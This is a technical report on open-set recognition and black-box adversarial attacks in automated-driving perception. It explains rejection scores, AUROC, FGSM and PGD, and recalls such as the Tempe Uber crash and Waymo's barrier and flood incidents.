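# Black-box attacks on open-set recognition and the detection of unknown objects in driving

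## Open-set recognition, adversarial inputs and how a vehicle perceives the road

Open-set recognition (OSR) is the task of sorting inputs into the classes a model learned in training (known classes) while rejecting inputs that belong to any other class (unknown classes). Automated driving needs a capability like this because no training set covers everything that can lie on a road. A vehicle whose perception software learned cars, cyclists and pedestrians will at some point encounter a ladder or an office chair.

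Attackers can also target the rejection step with adversarial inputs, which are altered on purpose to make a model err. Such an input may cause the model to assign an unknown object to a known class (false familiarity) or to reject an object it should recognise (false novelty). A black-box attacker does this without access to the model's parameters or gradients, using at most its outputs.

### The closed-set assumption

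An ordinary image classifier ends in a list of raw numbers, one per known class. These are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A model with three classes (car, pedestrian and bicycle) might produce logits of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1 when shown an office chair. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.73, 0.16 and 0.11, so the output is "car". The three probabilities must add up to 1, which leaves none for an unknown object. The 73% is also weaker evidence of a car than it seems, because logits of −8.0, −9.5 and −9.9 would give exactly the same probabilities. Softmax keeps only the differences between logits and loses their overall level.

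This design rests on the closed-set assumption, which holds that the inputs in use come from the same classes and the same kind of data as the inputs in training. Under it, a classifier may divide up the whole space of possible inputs among the known classes, including regions far from any training example. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, call those regions open space. Labelling anything there as a known class carries what they call open space risk:

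R = ∫ f(x) dx over open space / ∫ f(x) dx over the whole space

Here f(x) is 1 where the model assigns a known class and 0 where it rejects, so R is the share of the accepted region that lies far from the training data. A model could keep R small by rejecting nearly everything. The formal objective for OSR therefore minimises R together with the ordinary error on the training data. This objective is more useful for guiding design than for measurement, since unknown classes are by definition missing when the model is built.

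OSR is easy to confuse with classification with a reject option, an older idea in which the model gives no answer when its confidence is low. It might reject a blurred shape that could be a car or a truck, for instance, but the method still assumes that the shape is one of the two. The office chair might well be accepted, because the model's confidence was 73%.

Geng and colleagues also measure how open a test is as 1 − √(2C / (C + T)), where C is the number of classes in training and T the number in testing. A closed test scores 0, and a common exercise that trains on six of the ten handwritten digits and tests on all ten scores 0.13. T has no fixed value on a road because the number of classes a vehicle may encounter is not fixed.

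### Neighbouring tasks and their outputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the wider task of flagging inputs unlike the training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of shift. In semantic shift the class is new, as with a clothes rack in the road. In covariate shift the class is familiar but its appearance has changed, as with a car under snow. Most OOD research, like OSR, addresses semantic shift, and the remaining differences between the two are largely matters of convention. OSR benchmarks usually split one dataset by class, while OOD benchmarks usually treat one dataset as in-distribution and several others as OOD. OSR discourages training on extra data. OOD detection also covers more kinds of learning task.

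Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, tested leading methods from both fields in both settings and found a strong correlation between performance in one and performance in the other, so results from either field are relevant to driving. The distinction between the fields still matters on a winter road, where a detector that flags every unusual appearance would reject a snow-covered car as unknown, an error called false novelty.

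In their basic form, both tasks classify a whole image. A road scene contains many things, so driving research applies the tasks to smaller units, and the output sent to the rest of the vehicle depends on the unit used.

| Task | What it judges | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Open-set recognition | One image, or one object cut out of it | A known class or a rejection |
| OOD detection | Usually one image | A score, or an alarm that the input is unusual |
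| Open-set object detection | Each candidate object in a scene | Boxes with positions, each with a known class or "unknown" |
| Anomaly segmentation | Each pixel or lidar point | A map of anomaly scores, without classes |
| Open-set semantic segmentation | Each pixel or lidar point | A known class or "outlier" for every pixel or point |

Work such as *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) outputs boxes, which suit the later stages of driving software well because each box already marks an object that the software can track. The points in a score map must first be grouped into objects.

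Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026), in *DriveOSS*, show how the two kinds of segmentation fit together. For their dataset, they recorded real road scenes with six cameras and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. A segmentation model first gives every lidar point one of 19 known classes. Each point then gets a separate anomaly score, and any point scoring above a threshold is relabelled an "outlier". The annotators applied this label to objects outside the 19 classes that were on or right beside the drivable surface. Fixtures set back from the road, such as benches and bus shelters, were left out of the evaluation.

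### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

A rejection score is a number s(x) that the system compares with a threshold τ. Here a high score means the input is familiar (*DriveOSS* uses the opposite sign), so the system accepts the input when s(x) ≥ τ and rejects it otherwise. The simplest such score is the highest softmax probability.

The usual measure of a score's quality is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of known inputs accepted against the share of unknown inputs accepted as the threshold moves. The area equals the probability that a random known input scores higher than a random unknown one, with ties counting half. For example, if three known objects score 9, 7 and 5 and three unknown objects score 6, 3 and 2, the known object scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, all except 5 against 6, so AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value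 of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every unknown object scores higher than every known one.

AUROC involves no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods but awkward for judging a vehicle. With τ set at 4 in the example, the system accepts all three known objects and the unknown object that scored 6. If an attacker raises the unknown object's score of 3 to 4.5, AUROC stays at 0.89 because the order of the pairs has not changed, but the system now accepts two of the three unknown objects. If the attacker instead raises the 6 to 10, AUROC falls to 0.67 although no decision changes.

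On *DriveOSS*, the highest softmax probability reached an AUROC of only 26% with one lidar model, so the model tended to be more confident about unknown points than known ones. The best method reached 92%. Yan and colleagues then set its threshold to catch 95% of unknown points in validation data. At that threshold, the points it marked as outliers and the true outliers overlapped by only 1.07%, as a share of all points in either group. The likely reason is that the test frames average about 300 unknown points each, so even a modest rate of false alarms among the far more numerous known points will produce many more false detections than correct ones.

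### From the sensors to a driving decision

Autoware is an open-source software stack for automated vehicles. Its *Perception component design* describes a system that takes in camera images, lidar points and radar data. Detectors find the position, shape and class of each object, so classification is usually part of detection. A tracker follows the objects from frame to frame, a prediction module estimates where they will go, and the planner chooses a path and speed. Sun (2025), an engineer at the automated-driving company Motional, describes the same order and says that every object gets a lasting identity.

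Rejection can happen at several places along this path, and it can mean different things. Every detector has its own score threshold. In Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, the main lidar detector uses a threshold of 0.35. This detector would drop an office chair that scores 0.2 from its output rather than label it an "unknown object".

An object that the detector misses may still be detected another way. By default, a second process runs alongside the detector, removes the ground from the lidar data and groups the remaining points into clusters without using class labels. A cluster can start a new track, although the tracker treats its size and orientation as unreliable. The software's list of object classes also includes UNKNOWN, and in some sensor set-ups a further detector looks for small unknown objects. According to Autoware's *Perception*, the planning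 and control software also receives two outputs that do not use object classes, namely all points that are not ground and a grid that gives the probability of an obstacle in each cell.

The class label still affects later stages of the software. According to its documentation, *map_based_prediction*, Autoware's module for forecasting paths, needs each object's type as an input. The module that plans stops for obstacles checks whether an object's type requires stopping, and Autoware has a separate setting for how close unknown objects must be to the vehicle's path to count. Depending on the settings, changing the label alone can change whether the vehicle plans to stop. An unknown object is not necessarily dangerous, and the design excludes plastic bags and newspapers from the obstacles that the vehicle must avoid.

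Commercial systems separate the stages less sharply. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that encode information without labelling it. A vision-language model, trained on text as well as images, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. The network and the model both feed a decoder that predicts other road users' behaviour and generates trajectories, and a separate layer checks those trajectories before the vehicle follows them. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds the design close to what Tesla and Wayve describe. Such a system may have no single score whose threshold decides what counts as unknown, so an assessor has to find where the equivalent decision is made. The range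 of sensors also matters, because an attack on camera images leaves the lidar data untouched. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that cameras alone are not enough for full autonomy.

### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation δ is a small change to an input x, chosen to make the model make a mistake on x + δ. The perturbation budget ε limits its size. The limit is most commonly set on the max norm, so no pixel value may change by more than ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, a budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to eight steps.

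Such small changes can have a large effect because they add up across many pixels. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) illustrates this with a weighted sum of pixel values. Changing each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by ε·m·n, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If m is 0.01 and ε is 0.007, less than two steps on a 255-step scale, the sum increases by about 10.5. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out.

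A neural network is not a single weighted sum, but its gradient gives the direction in which each pixel raises the loss, the training measure of how wrong the output is. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step that way:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The attack computes how the loss L of a model with parameters θ changes with each pixel, given the correct label y. It keeps only the sign of each change and moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction. On images of handwritten digits, with a generous budget of 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. The network's average confidence in those errors was 97.6%, so a rule that rejected only uncertain outputs would have accepted most of them.

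The method has held up better than their explanation of why it works, which assumes that the path from an original image to its altered version stays within roughly one linear piece of the network's function. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced networks' behaviour along such paths and found that they cross many linear pieces.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step at a smaller size:

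xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

The step size is α. After each step, the projection Π moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back to the limit, and the next step uses a new gradient. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at different points but with very similar losses, and the team conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

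Both formulas require a correct label y, but an unknown object belongs to none of the model's classes. An attacker can target an open-set system by replacing the loss with the rejection score s(x). The attacker can then step along the gradient of s(x) to make an unknown object look more familiar, or against it to make a known object look unfamiliar.

### White-box and black-box access

FGSM and PGD need the gradient, and computing it directly requires the model's parameters. White-box attacks use the target's parameters and gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker works without them and can either compute the gradient on a different model and hope the perturbation also works on the target, or submit many inputs to the target and use the outputs to estimate a good direction for the perturbation.

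Definitions of "black-box" differ in how much the attacker may know. In its taxonomy of attacks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), reserves the term for attackers with minimal knowledge of the system, and calls an attack gray-box when the attacker knows, for example, the architecture but not the parameters. Mądry and colleagues also apply "black-box" to an attacker who knows the rough architecture and the training data. Here the term covers any attack made without the target's parameters or gradients, so a reported black-box success may still have relied on considerable knowledge of the target.

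A network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attack correctly classified 46% of a standard set of small colour photographs under their strongest white-box attack, and more than 64% under black-box attack. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical kind, and says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to understand the worst case.

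## What can happen when a vehicle meets an object it does not recognise

The danger from an object that a vehicle does not recognise depends on how the vehicle responds. The detector may miss the object, the classifier may mistake it for a known class, or the software may flag it as unknown but then handle it badly. The software may also reject a familiar object as unknown. Each of these errors can cause the planner to choose the wrong manoeuvre for a different reason.

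### From a perception error to a wrong movement

Suppose an office chair is lying in the lane. If the detector misses it, the planner receives a description of an empty road and keeps its speed. As the vehicle gets closer, the chair fills more of the camera image and returns more lidar points, so the detector may well report it eventually. The harm then depends on how late the report comes. Obstacle detection that needs no class label can sometimes report the chair sooner.

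When a perception system mistakes an unknown object for a familiar one, the planner still accounts for the object but relies on a wrong prediction of how it will behave. For instance, the system may predict that a chair labelled "car" will keep moving with the traffic. The planner might then follow the chair at a distance suited to a moving car, when it should be stopping.

A vehicle may also detect an object but fail to avoid it because its perception software underestimates the damage a collision would cause. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the company's robotaxis could hit a pole that stood within the road boundaries and in their intended path. The conditions included a map that showed no hard road edge in front of the pole and a perception system that gave the pole a "low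 damage score".

Labelling an object correctly gives only partial protection, because the vehicle must also predict how the object will move. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) concerns Waymo software that incorrectly predicted another vehicle's motion. In December 2023, a Waymo vehicle in Phoenix made contact with a pickup truck that was being towed backwards. Pickup trucks are common on American roads, but they rarely travel backwards in traffic.

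Flagging the chair as unknown is correct, but it leaves the planner with an object that has no class and therefore no typical behaviour. The planner can treat the object as fixed, allow for movement in any direction, slow down or stop, and any of these can be a mistake. Treating an unknown animal as fixed does not allow for it walking into the lane, while stopping for every unknown scrap of paper would make the vehicle a hazard to others. A better rejection score will not prevent these mistakes, because the object has already been correctly flagged as unknown.

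False novelty can do harm in two ways. If the software relabels a cyclist as unknown, the planner no longer receives a forecast specific to cyclists and may underestimate the danger. Alternatively, the planner may respond cautiously to the unknown label and brake hard for something harmless.

Braking unnecessarily is dangerous mainly because other vehicles may be close behind. If two vehicles travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h, or about 45 mph) and can brake equally hard, the one behind needs a gap at least as long as the distance it covers before its driver reacts. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 30 m, so with a gap of 20 m that driver will hit the vehicle in front.

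NHTSA investigated sudden braking in a fleet of 258 vehicles from another robotaxi company, Zoox. *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (NHTSA, 2025) concluded that the vehicles' hard braking had contributed to four collisions. Each involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist, and three caused injury. Zoox acknowledged that its software may have "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked harder than necessary. Neither the company's statement nor the agency's summary identifies what the software misread, so the case shows that needless braking is dangerous but not that the software braked because it had rejected a familiar object as unknown.

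### What a second of delay costs

Missed objects, wrong labels and poor handling of unknowns often have the same practical effect, which is that the vehicle starts to brake late. The distance it needs to stop is

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay before braking and a the deceleration. At 20 m/s, every second of delay uses 20 m. Braking at 7 m/s² then takes 400/14, or about 29 m. The total is 49 m after a delay of one second and 69 m after two.

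A short delay in braking can cause a collision. A vehicle that starts braking 40 m from the office chair stops with 11 m to spare. If it starts one second later, it has only 20 m left and hits the chair at about 11 m/s (25 mph).

These figures assume that the brakes reach full force at once. If deceleration can increase by only 5 m/s² each second, a limit that applied in the crash described next, reaching 7 m/s² takes 1.4 seconds. In that time the vehicle covers most of the 29 m it would otherwise need to stop, and the total stopping distance grows to about 42 m. An assessor who knows only the maximum braking force will therefore underestimate how early the perception software has to be right.

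### The Tempe crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had fitted the vehicle, a Volvo SUV, with an automated driving system still under development. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before impact from the system's data. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the vehicle was about 107 m away and travelling at 44 mph, almost the 20 m/s of the example. That was ample room to stop. The timeline in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* shows what the system did as the vehicle covered that distance.

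| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the test vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
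| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the test vehicle's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the test vehicle's lane; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; plan for a gradual slowdown |

The system predicted an object's path from its class and its tracking history, which was the positions where the system had already seen it. The class determined the object's assumed goal, so a vehicle or bicycle in a travel lane would normally be expected to move along that lane. Whenever the object's class changed, the system stopped using the earlier positions and in effect started again with a new object.

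The result was worse when the system labelled an object "other", meaning unknown, because it assigned such objects no goal and treated their current position as fixed. It considered them possible obstacles only if that position was directly in the vehicle's path. The system therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each either standing still or moving along the next lane. None of its predictions put her in front of the vehicle until 1.5 seconds before impact.

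The sensors had supplied enough information for a better prediction. A sequence of positions moving across the road indicates that an object is crossing, whatever it is, but NTSB found that the system discarded the earlier positions when the object's label changed. How often the label changed therefore mattered, as well as whether it was correct. If the detector had labelled the pedestrian a bicycle throughout, it would still have been wrong, but the software would have kept using her earlier positions to predict her path.

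The system in the Tempe crash had a "pedestrian" class but never assigned it to the woman, so this was not a simple encounter with an unknown class. When the system labelled her "vehicle" or "bicycle", it confused one known class with another. When it labelled her "other", it mistook a known class for an unknown one (false novelty) and then handled the result poorly. The investigators do not report whether the training data contained people pushing bicycles.

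Even a correct label might not have been enough, because the system's design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk and gave pedestrians there no explicit goal. The system could still predict a walking person's path from their observed speed, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) treats the omission as a failure to manage a foreseeable risk. ATG's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing mid-block.

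In the final second and a half, late recognition combined with the rules for braking. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the object on the right. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible. The vehicle was then roughly 22 m from the point of impact, and stopping from 43 mph at the system's limit of 7 m/s² would have taken about 27 m, even with instant full braking.

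The system did not brake at that point because, when it detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second or until the operator took over. During this period, it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when the period began. Afterwards, it would brake up to its limit only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, without braking hard to make the impact less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. The vehicle hit the woman at 39 mph.

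ATG told investigators that it had introduced the suppression because it feared false alarms would lead to extreme manoeuvres. This precaution contributed to the vehicle's failure to brake for a person. For someone setting a rejection threshold, the most useful lesson of the crash is that if a perception system raises too many false alarms, its developers may add a delay later in the system that also slows the response to real hazards.

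Several causes were unrelated to the perception system. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. The operator was streaming a video on a phone, spent about a third of the driving time looking down, and looked up only about a second before impact. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and begin a response that could prevent the collision. About five months before the crash, ATG had reduced the crew from two operators to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed video from the operator-facing cameras.

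ATG had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its system was driving, because both sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car's standard system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

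The investigators concluded that ATG's poor risk assessment and oversight, the state's weak supervision of testing, and the woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs all contributed to the crash. Better recognition could have prevented the death, but so could several other safeguards that ATG had weakened or left out.

After the crash, ATG changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It removed the suppression and allowed braking even when this could only reduce the severity of an impact. It also raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase, from 5 m/s³ to 20 m/s³, which would shorten the 42 m stop in the earlier example to about 32 m.

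ATG then ran the new software on the recorded sensor data. The company reported that the system would have classified the woman correctly at 88 m and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Because the new version also contained other improvements, the test cannot show how much any single change contributed. ATG also reported no increase in false emergency braking without the suppression, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, and a car braking from that speed at 7 m/s² needs only about 9 m to stop.

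### Recalls of vehicles in service

An unusual amount of the system's internal record became public after the Tempe crash. Reports on commercial robotaxis are shorter and seldom include the labels the software assigned, so classifying an incident as one of the four failures usually involves some guesswork.

In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles that could hit chains, gates and similar barriers when running earlier software (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025). NHTSA had cited seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo later told the agency of nine more, the last in December 2024. Nobody was injured in any of the 16. Waymo had already finished updating the fleet by 26 December 2024, and said the new software made these collisions much less likely.

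The report attributes the collisions to the way the vehicle detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection". This could mean that the detector missed a chain, that the software took it for something harmless, or that the planner handled it badly. Each failure would need a different repair. A missed detection is plausible for a chain, which is thin and may return few lidar points, but less so for a gate.

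The report also does not state whether the training data included chains and gates. Waymo had identified them as an area for improvement before the investigation began, so the company knew of the category by then. A model can also perform badly on a class that appears often in its training data. These 16 collisions are therefore evidence that an automated vehicle can hit unusual barriers, but much weaker evidence that open-set recognition failed.

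NHTSA told Waymo in *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) that several of the incidents under investigation involved clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid. The investigation also covered other behaviour, including collisions with parked vehicles and driving in lanes meant for oncoming traffic. It ended in July 2025, after 14 months, according to US law firm Husch Blackwell's *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation* (2025).

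The evidence is clearer for a hazard that the vehicle detected and then handled badly. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo vehicle reached a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the vehicle detected water that might be too deep to cross and continued at reduced speed. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) adds that floodwater in San Antonio swept the vehicle into a creek, where crews recovered it four days later.

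The planner slowed the vehicle when it should have stopped it. Slowing down is a reasonable response to many uncertain objects because it gives the vehicle time for a better look, but it does little good if the vehicle then drives into the hazard. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As a first remedy, Waymo kept them away from places and weather in which a fast road was likely to flood, while it worked on a permanent one. That reduces exposure to the hazard but does not fix the planner's decision to slow without stopping.

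A second 2026 recall concerned freeway construction zones and covered 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April in which vehicles did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven more vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that a passenger in one May incident said the vehicle sped up despite construction signs and lights.

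Waymo said that in the Bay Area events its software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first is a planning error and the second a perception error, and the company did not distinguish between them. Any method that looks for unknown objects one at a time could miss a construction zone, because cones and signs are ordinary objects. A detector could label each of them correctly while the software missed what a row of cones means, and a novelty score for each object would then raise no alarm.

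The June software update addressed both explanations and also made vehicles slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June. The problem came back in November, when California barred Waymo's vehicles from freeways after a series of incidents in active construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway operations across the US, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times, 20 November).

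Waymo had filed two further recalls the day before. One concerned vehicles that might enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. The company said this had caused no reported collisions or injuries and it was still working on a remedy. The other concerned intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a vehicle obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Like the Tempe crash, this collision suggests that how a system uses earlier observations can matter as much as what it recognises at a given moment, although the published account does not explain in detail how the software made its decisions.

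Software fixes need checking after release. In November, NHTSA opened a separate query into whether an update from late 2025 had failed to stop Waymo vehicles from passing school buses with flashing red lights. The Straits Times reported that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

### The investigation of Avride

NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a smaller developer with an estimated fleet of 200 vehicles, on 6 May 2026, after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin and one alleged minor injury (*Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness*, 2026). An operator was in the driver's seat during every crash. Agency staff watched video of each crash and saw vehicles change lanes into other traffic, fail to slow for stopped or slow vehicles ahead, and strike stationary objects that partly blocked the lane.

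Those stationary objects are the part of the case most relevant to this report. The opening document does not specify what they were or how Avride's software labelled them, and most of the listed behaviour involves other vehicles, which any driving system must have learned to recognise. NHTSA's stated concern was competence and excessive assertiveness in driving, and such problems could arise even with perfect recognition.

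Avride's recall in August left the question open because it does not cover collisions with stationary objects. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) covers 223 vehicles and deals with sideways movements into an adjacent lane, such as merges and abrupt steering. Avride wrote that the software could carry out inaccurate manoeuvres "with high confidence", and that operators could have too little warning to correct them. A human supervisor is a weak safeguard against an error that the system does not signal, as the Tempe operator's single second of attention had already suggested. The recall report refers to 21 incidents, while the opening document lists 16 crashes.

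### Accidents and attacks

No attack is reported as the cause in any of the investigations or recalls described here. The failures came from design choices, software errors and gaps in supervision. Neither these failures nor experiments in which researchers staged attacks on signs show how often attackers interfere with vehicles.

The accidents are still relevant to security because they show errors an attacker might try to cause. In the system ATG used in 2018, changing an object's label was enough to remove its tracking history from the prediction, so an attack would not have needed to make a person disappear from the sensor data. A log of only labels and predicted paths might look much the same after an attack as after an ordinary error. To tell them apart, investigators would need the original sensor data and a way to test whether a small change in it had altered the result.

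## Choosing a rejection score and setting its threshold

Each family of rejection scores measures something different, so a score that catches an office chair may miss another unknown object.

### Maximum softmax probability and maximum logit

The formula for the maximum softmax probability is

s(x) = maxᵢ [exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)]

It measures how far the top class is ahead of the other known classes. The maximum logit score leaves out the normalisation and measures the strength of the evidence for the top class itself:

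s(x) = maxᵢ zᵢ

Suppose a classifier outputs logits of 9, 2 and 1 for one object and 3, −4 and −5 for another. The top logit leads the others by 7 and 8 for both objects, so softmax gives both a top probability of 0.9988, and no threshold on that probability could separate them. A threshold of 5 on the maximum logit would accept the first object and reject the second.

The level of the logits carries information because of how training shapes a network's features, the last-layer numbers whose weighted sums give the logits. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, trained a small network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The features of all images had a similar overall size at first, but during training they grew much more for known classes than for unknown ones. Larger features lower the training loss on images the network classifies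 correctly, while the loss pushes the features of difficult images towards zero. Unknown objects tend to behave like difficult images.

Softmax reflects some of this, since larger features also widen the gaps between logits, but the top probability soon saturates. Doubling logits of 9, 2 and 1 raises it only from 0.9988 to 0.999999.

The maximum logit's advantage over softmax is small and depends on the measure. In five tests in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022), its AUROC was 0.005 to 0.033 higher. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) instead fixed a threshold in advance and measured overall accuracy, including whether accepted objects got the right label. Softmax did better in 18 of the 20 combinations of network and unknown data. A likely reason is that softmax gives low scores to many known objects that the classifier mislabels, and rejecting these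 does not lower accuracy because they count as errors either way.

### OpenMax

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) replaced softmax with OpenMax, which adds an unknown class and uses the whole pattern of logits. For example, a photograph of a hammerhead shark should also raise the logits for other sharks and for whales, but not the one for baseballs. An unknown object may produce a high top logit without matching the rest of the pattern for that class.

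Two steps prepare the model after ordinary training:

1. For each known class, average the logits of the training images that the network classified correctly. The result is the class's mean activation vector.
2. Measure how far each of those images lies from the mean, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances (the 20 largest in the main experiments). This gives a function F(d) that rises from 0 to 1 as a distance d becomes too extreme for the class.

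Three more steps apply to every new input:

3. Rank the logits and reduce the α highest ones. The class with rank r gets the weight ω = 1 − ((α − r)/α) · F(d), where d is the input's distance from that class's mean. All other classes keep a weight of 1.
4. Add up everything removed from the logits and make the total the logit of a new class 0, which stands for "unknown".
5. Apply softmax to all N + 1 revised logits:

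P(j) = exp(ωⱼzⱼ) / [exp(z₀) + Σᵢ exp(ωᵢzᵢ)], with z₀ = Σᵢ (1 − ωᵢ)zᵢ

For class 0, the numerator is exp(z₀). The system rejects the input if class 0 has the highest probability, or if the highest probability falls below a threshold. Step 3 is worth checking in any implementation, because the printed algorithm has only the exponential part of the Weibull formula where F(d) belongs. That would make the weight rise with distance, contrary to the paper's explanation.

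If the logits are again 9, 2 and 1, α is 3, and F(d) is 0.9 for the top two classes, the weights are 0.4, 0.7 and 1. The logits become 3.6, 1.4 and 1, and the 6 removed from them goes to class 0. The probability of "unknown" is then 0.90, whereas softmax on the original logits would have accepted the object with a probability of 0.9988.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images: 50,000 from known classes, 15,000 from unknown ones, and 15,000 artificial images designed to draw confident but meaningless labels. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, or 4.3% of the total. Bendale and Boult also proved that OpenMax limits open space risk, measured by distance between logit patterns. The proof does not rule out accepting an unknown object whose pattern lies close to a class mean, and they expected an unfamiliar kind of shark to be accepted this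 way. Rabinowitz and colleagues judge that OpenMax did not do much better in experiments than a good ordinary classifier.

### Distance and reconstruction error

Distance scores compare an input's features with those of the training data. The Mahalanobis score uses the distance to the nearest class mean:

s(x) = −minₖ (f − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μₖ)

Here f is the input's feature vector, μₖ is the mean for class k, and Σ describes how the features vary together within classes. Dividing by that variation gives less weight to deviations in directions where objects of the same class differ a lot. A nearest-neighbour score instead uses the distance from f to the closest training image's feature vector, usually after scaling all feature vectors to the same length.

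Which family works better depends on the unknown objects. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) compares the scores on one benchmark that draws unknown images from several sources. The figures are AUROC in per cent.

| Unknown images | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 78.0 | 78.8 | 74.0 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 75.9 | 76.3 | 72.7 |
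| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 76.8 | 77.2 | 91.3 |
| Textures | 74.1 | 75.8 | 91.0 |

The nearest-neighbour score has the best average of the three, but its lead comes from images that look nothing like ordinary photographs of objects. Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, also found that the best score depends on how closely the unknown classes are related to the known ones. They trained networks on some species of birds or insects and tested them on increasingly distant relatives, and scores based on the classifier's output did best on the closest relatives. An unusual vehicle on the road is more like a close relative than like a handwritten digit, so an average dominated by digits and textures is a poor guide for driving.

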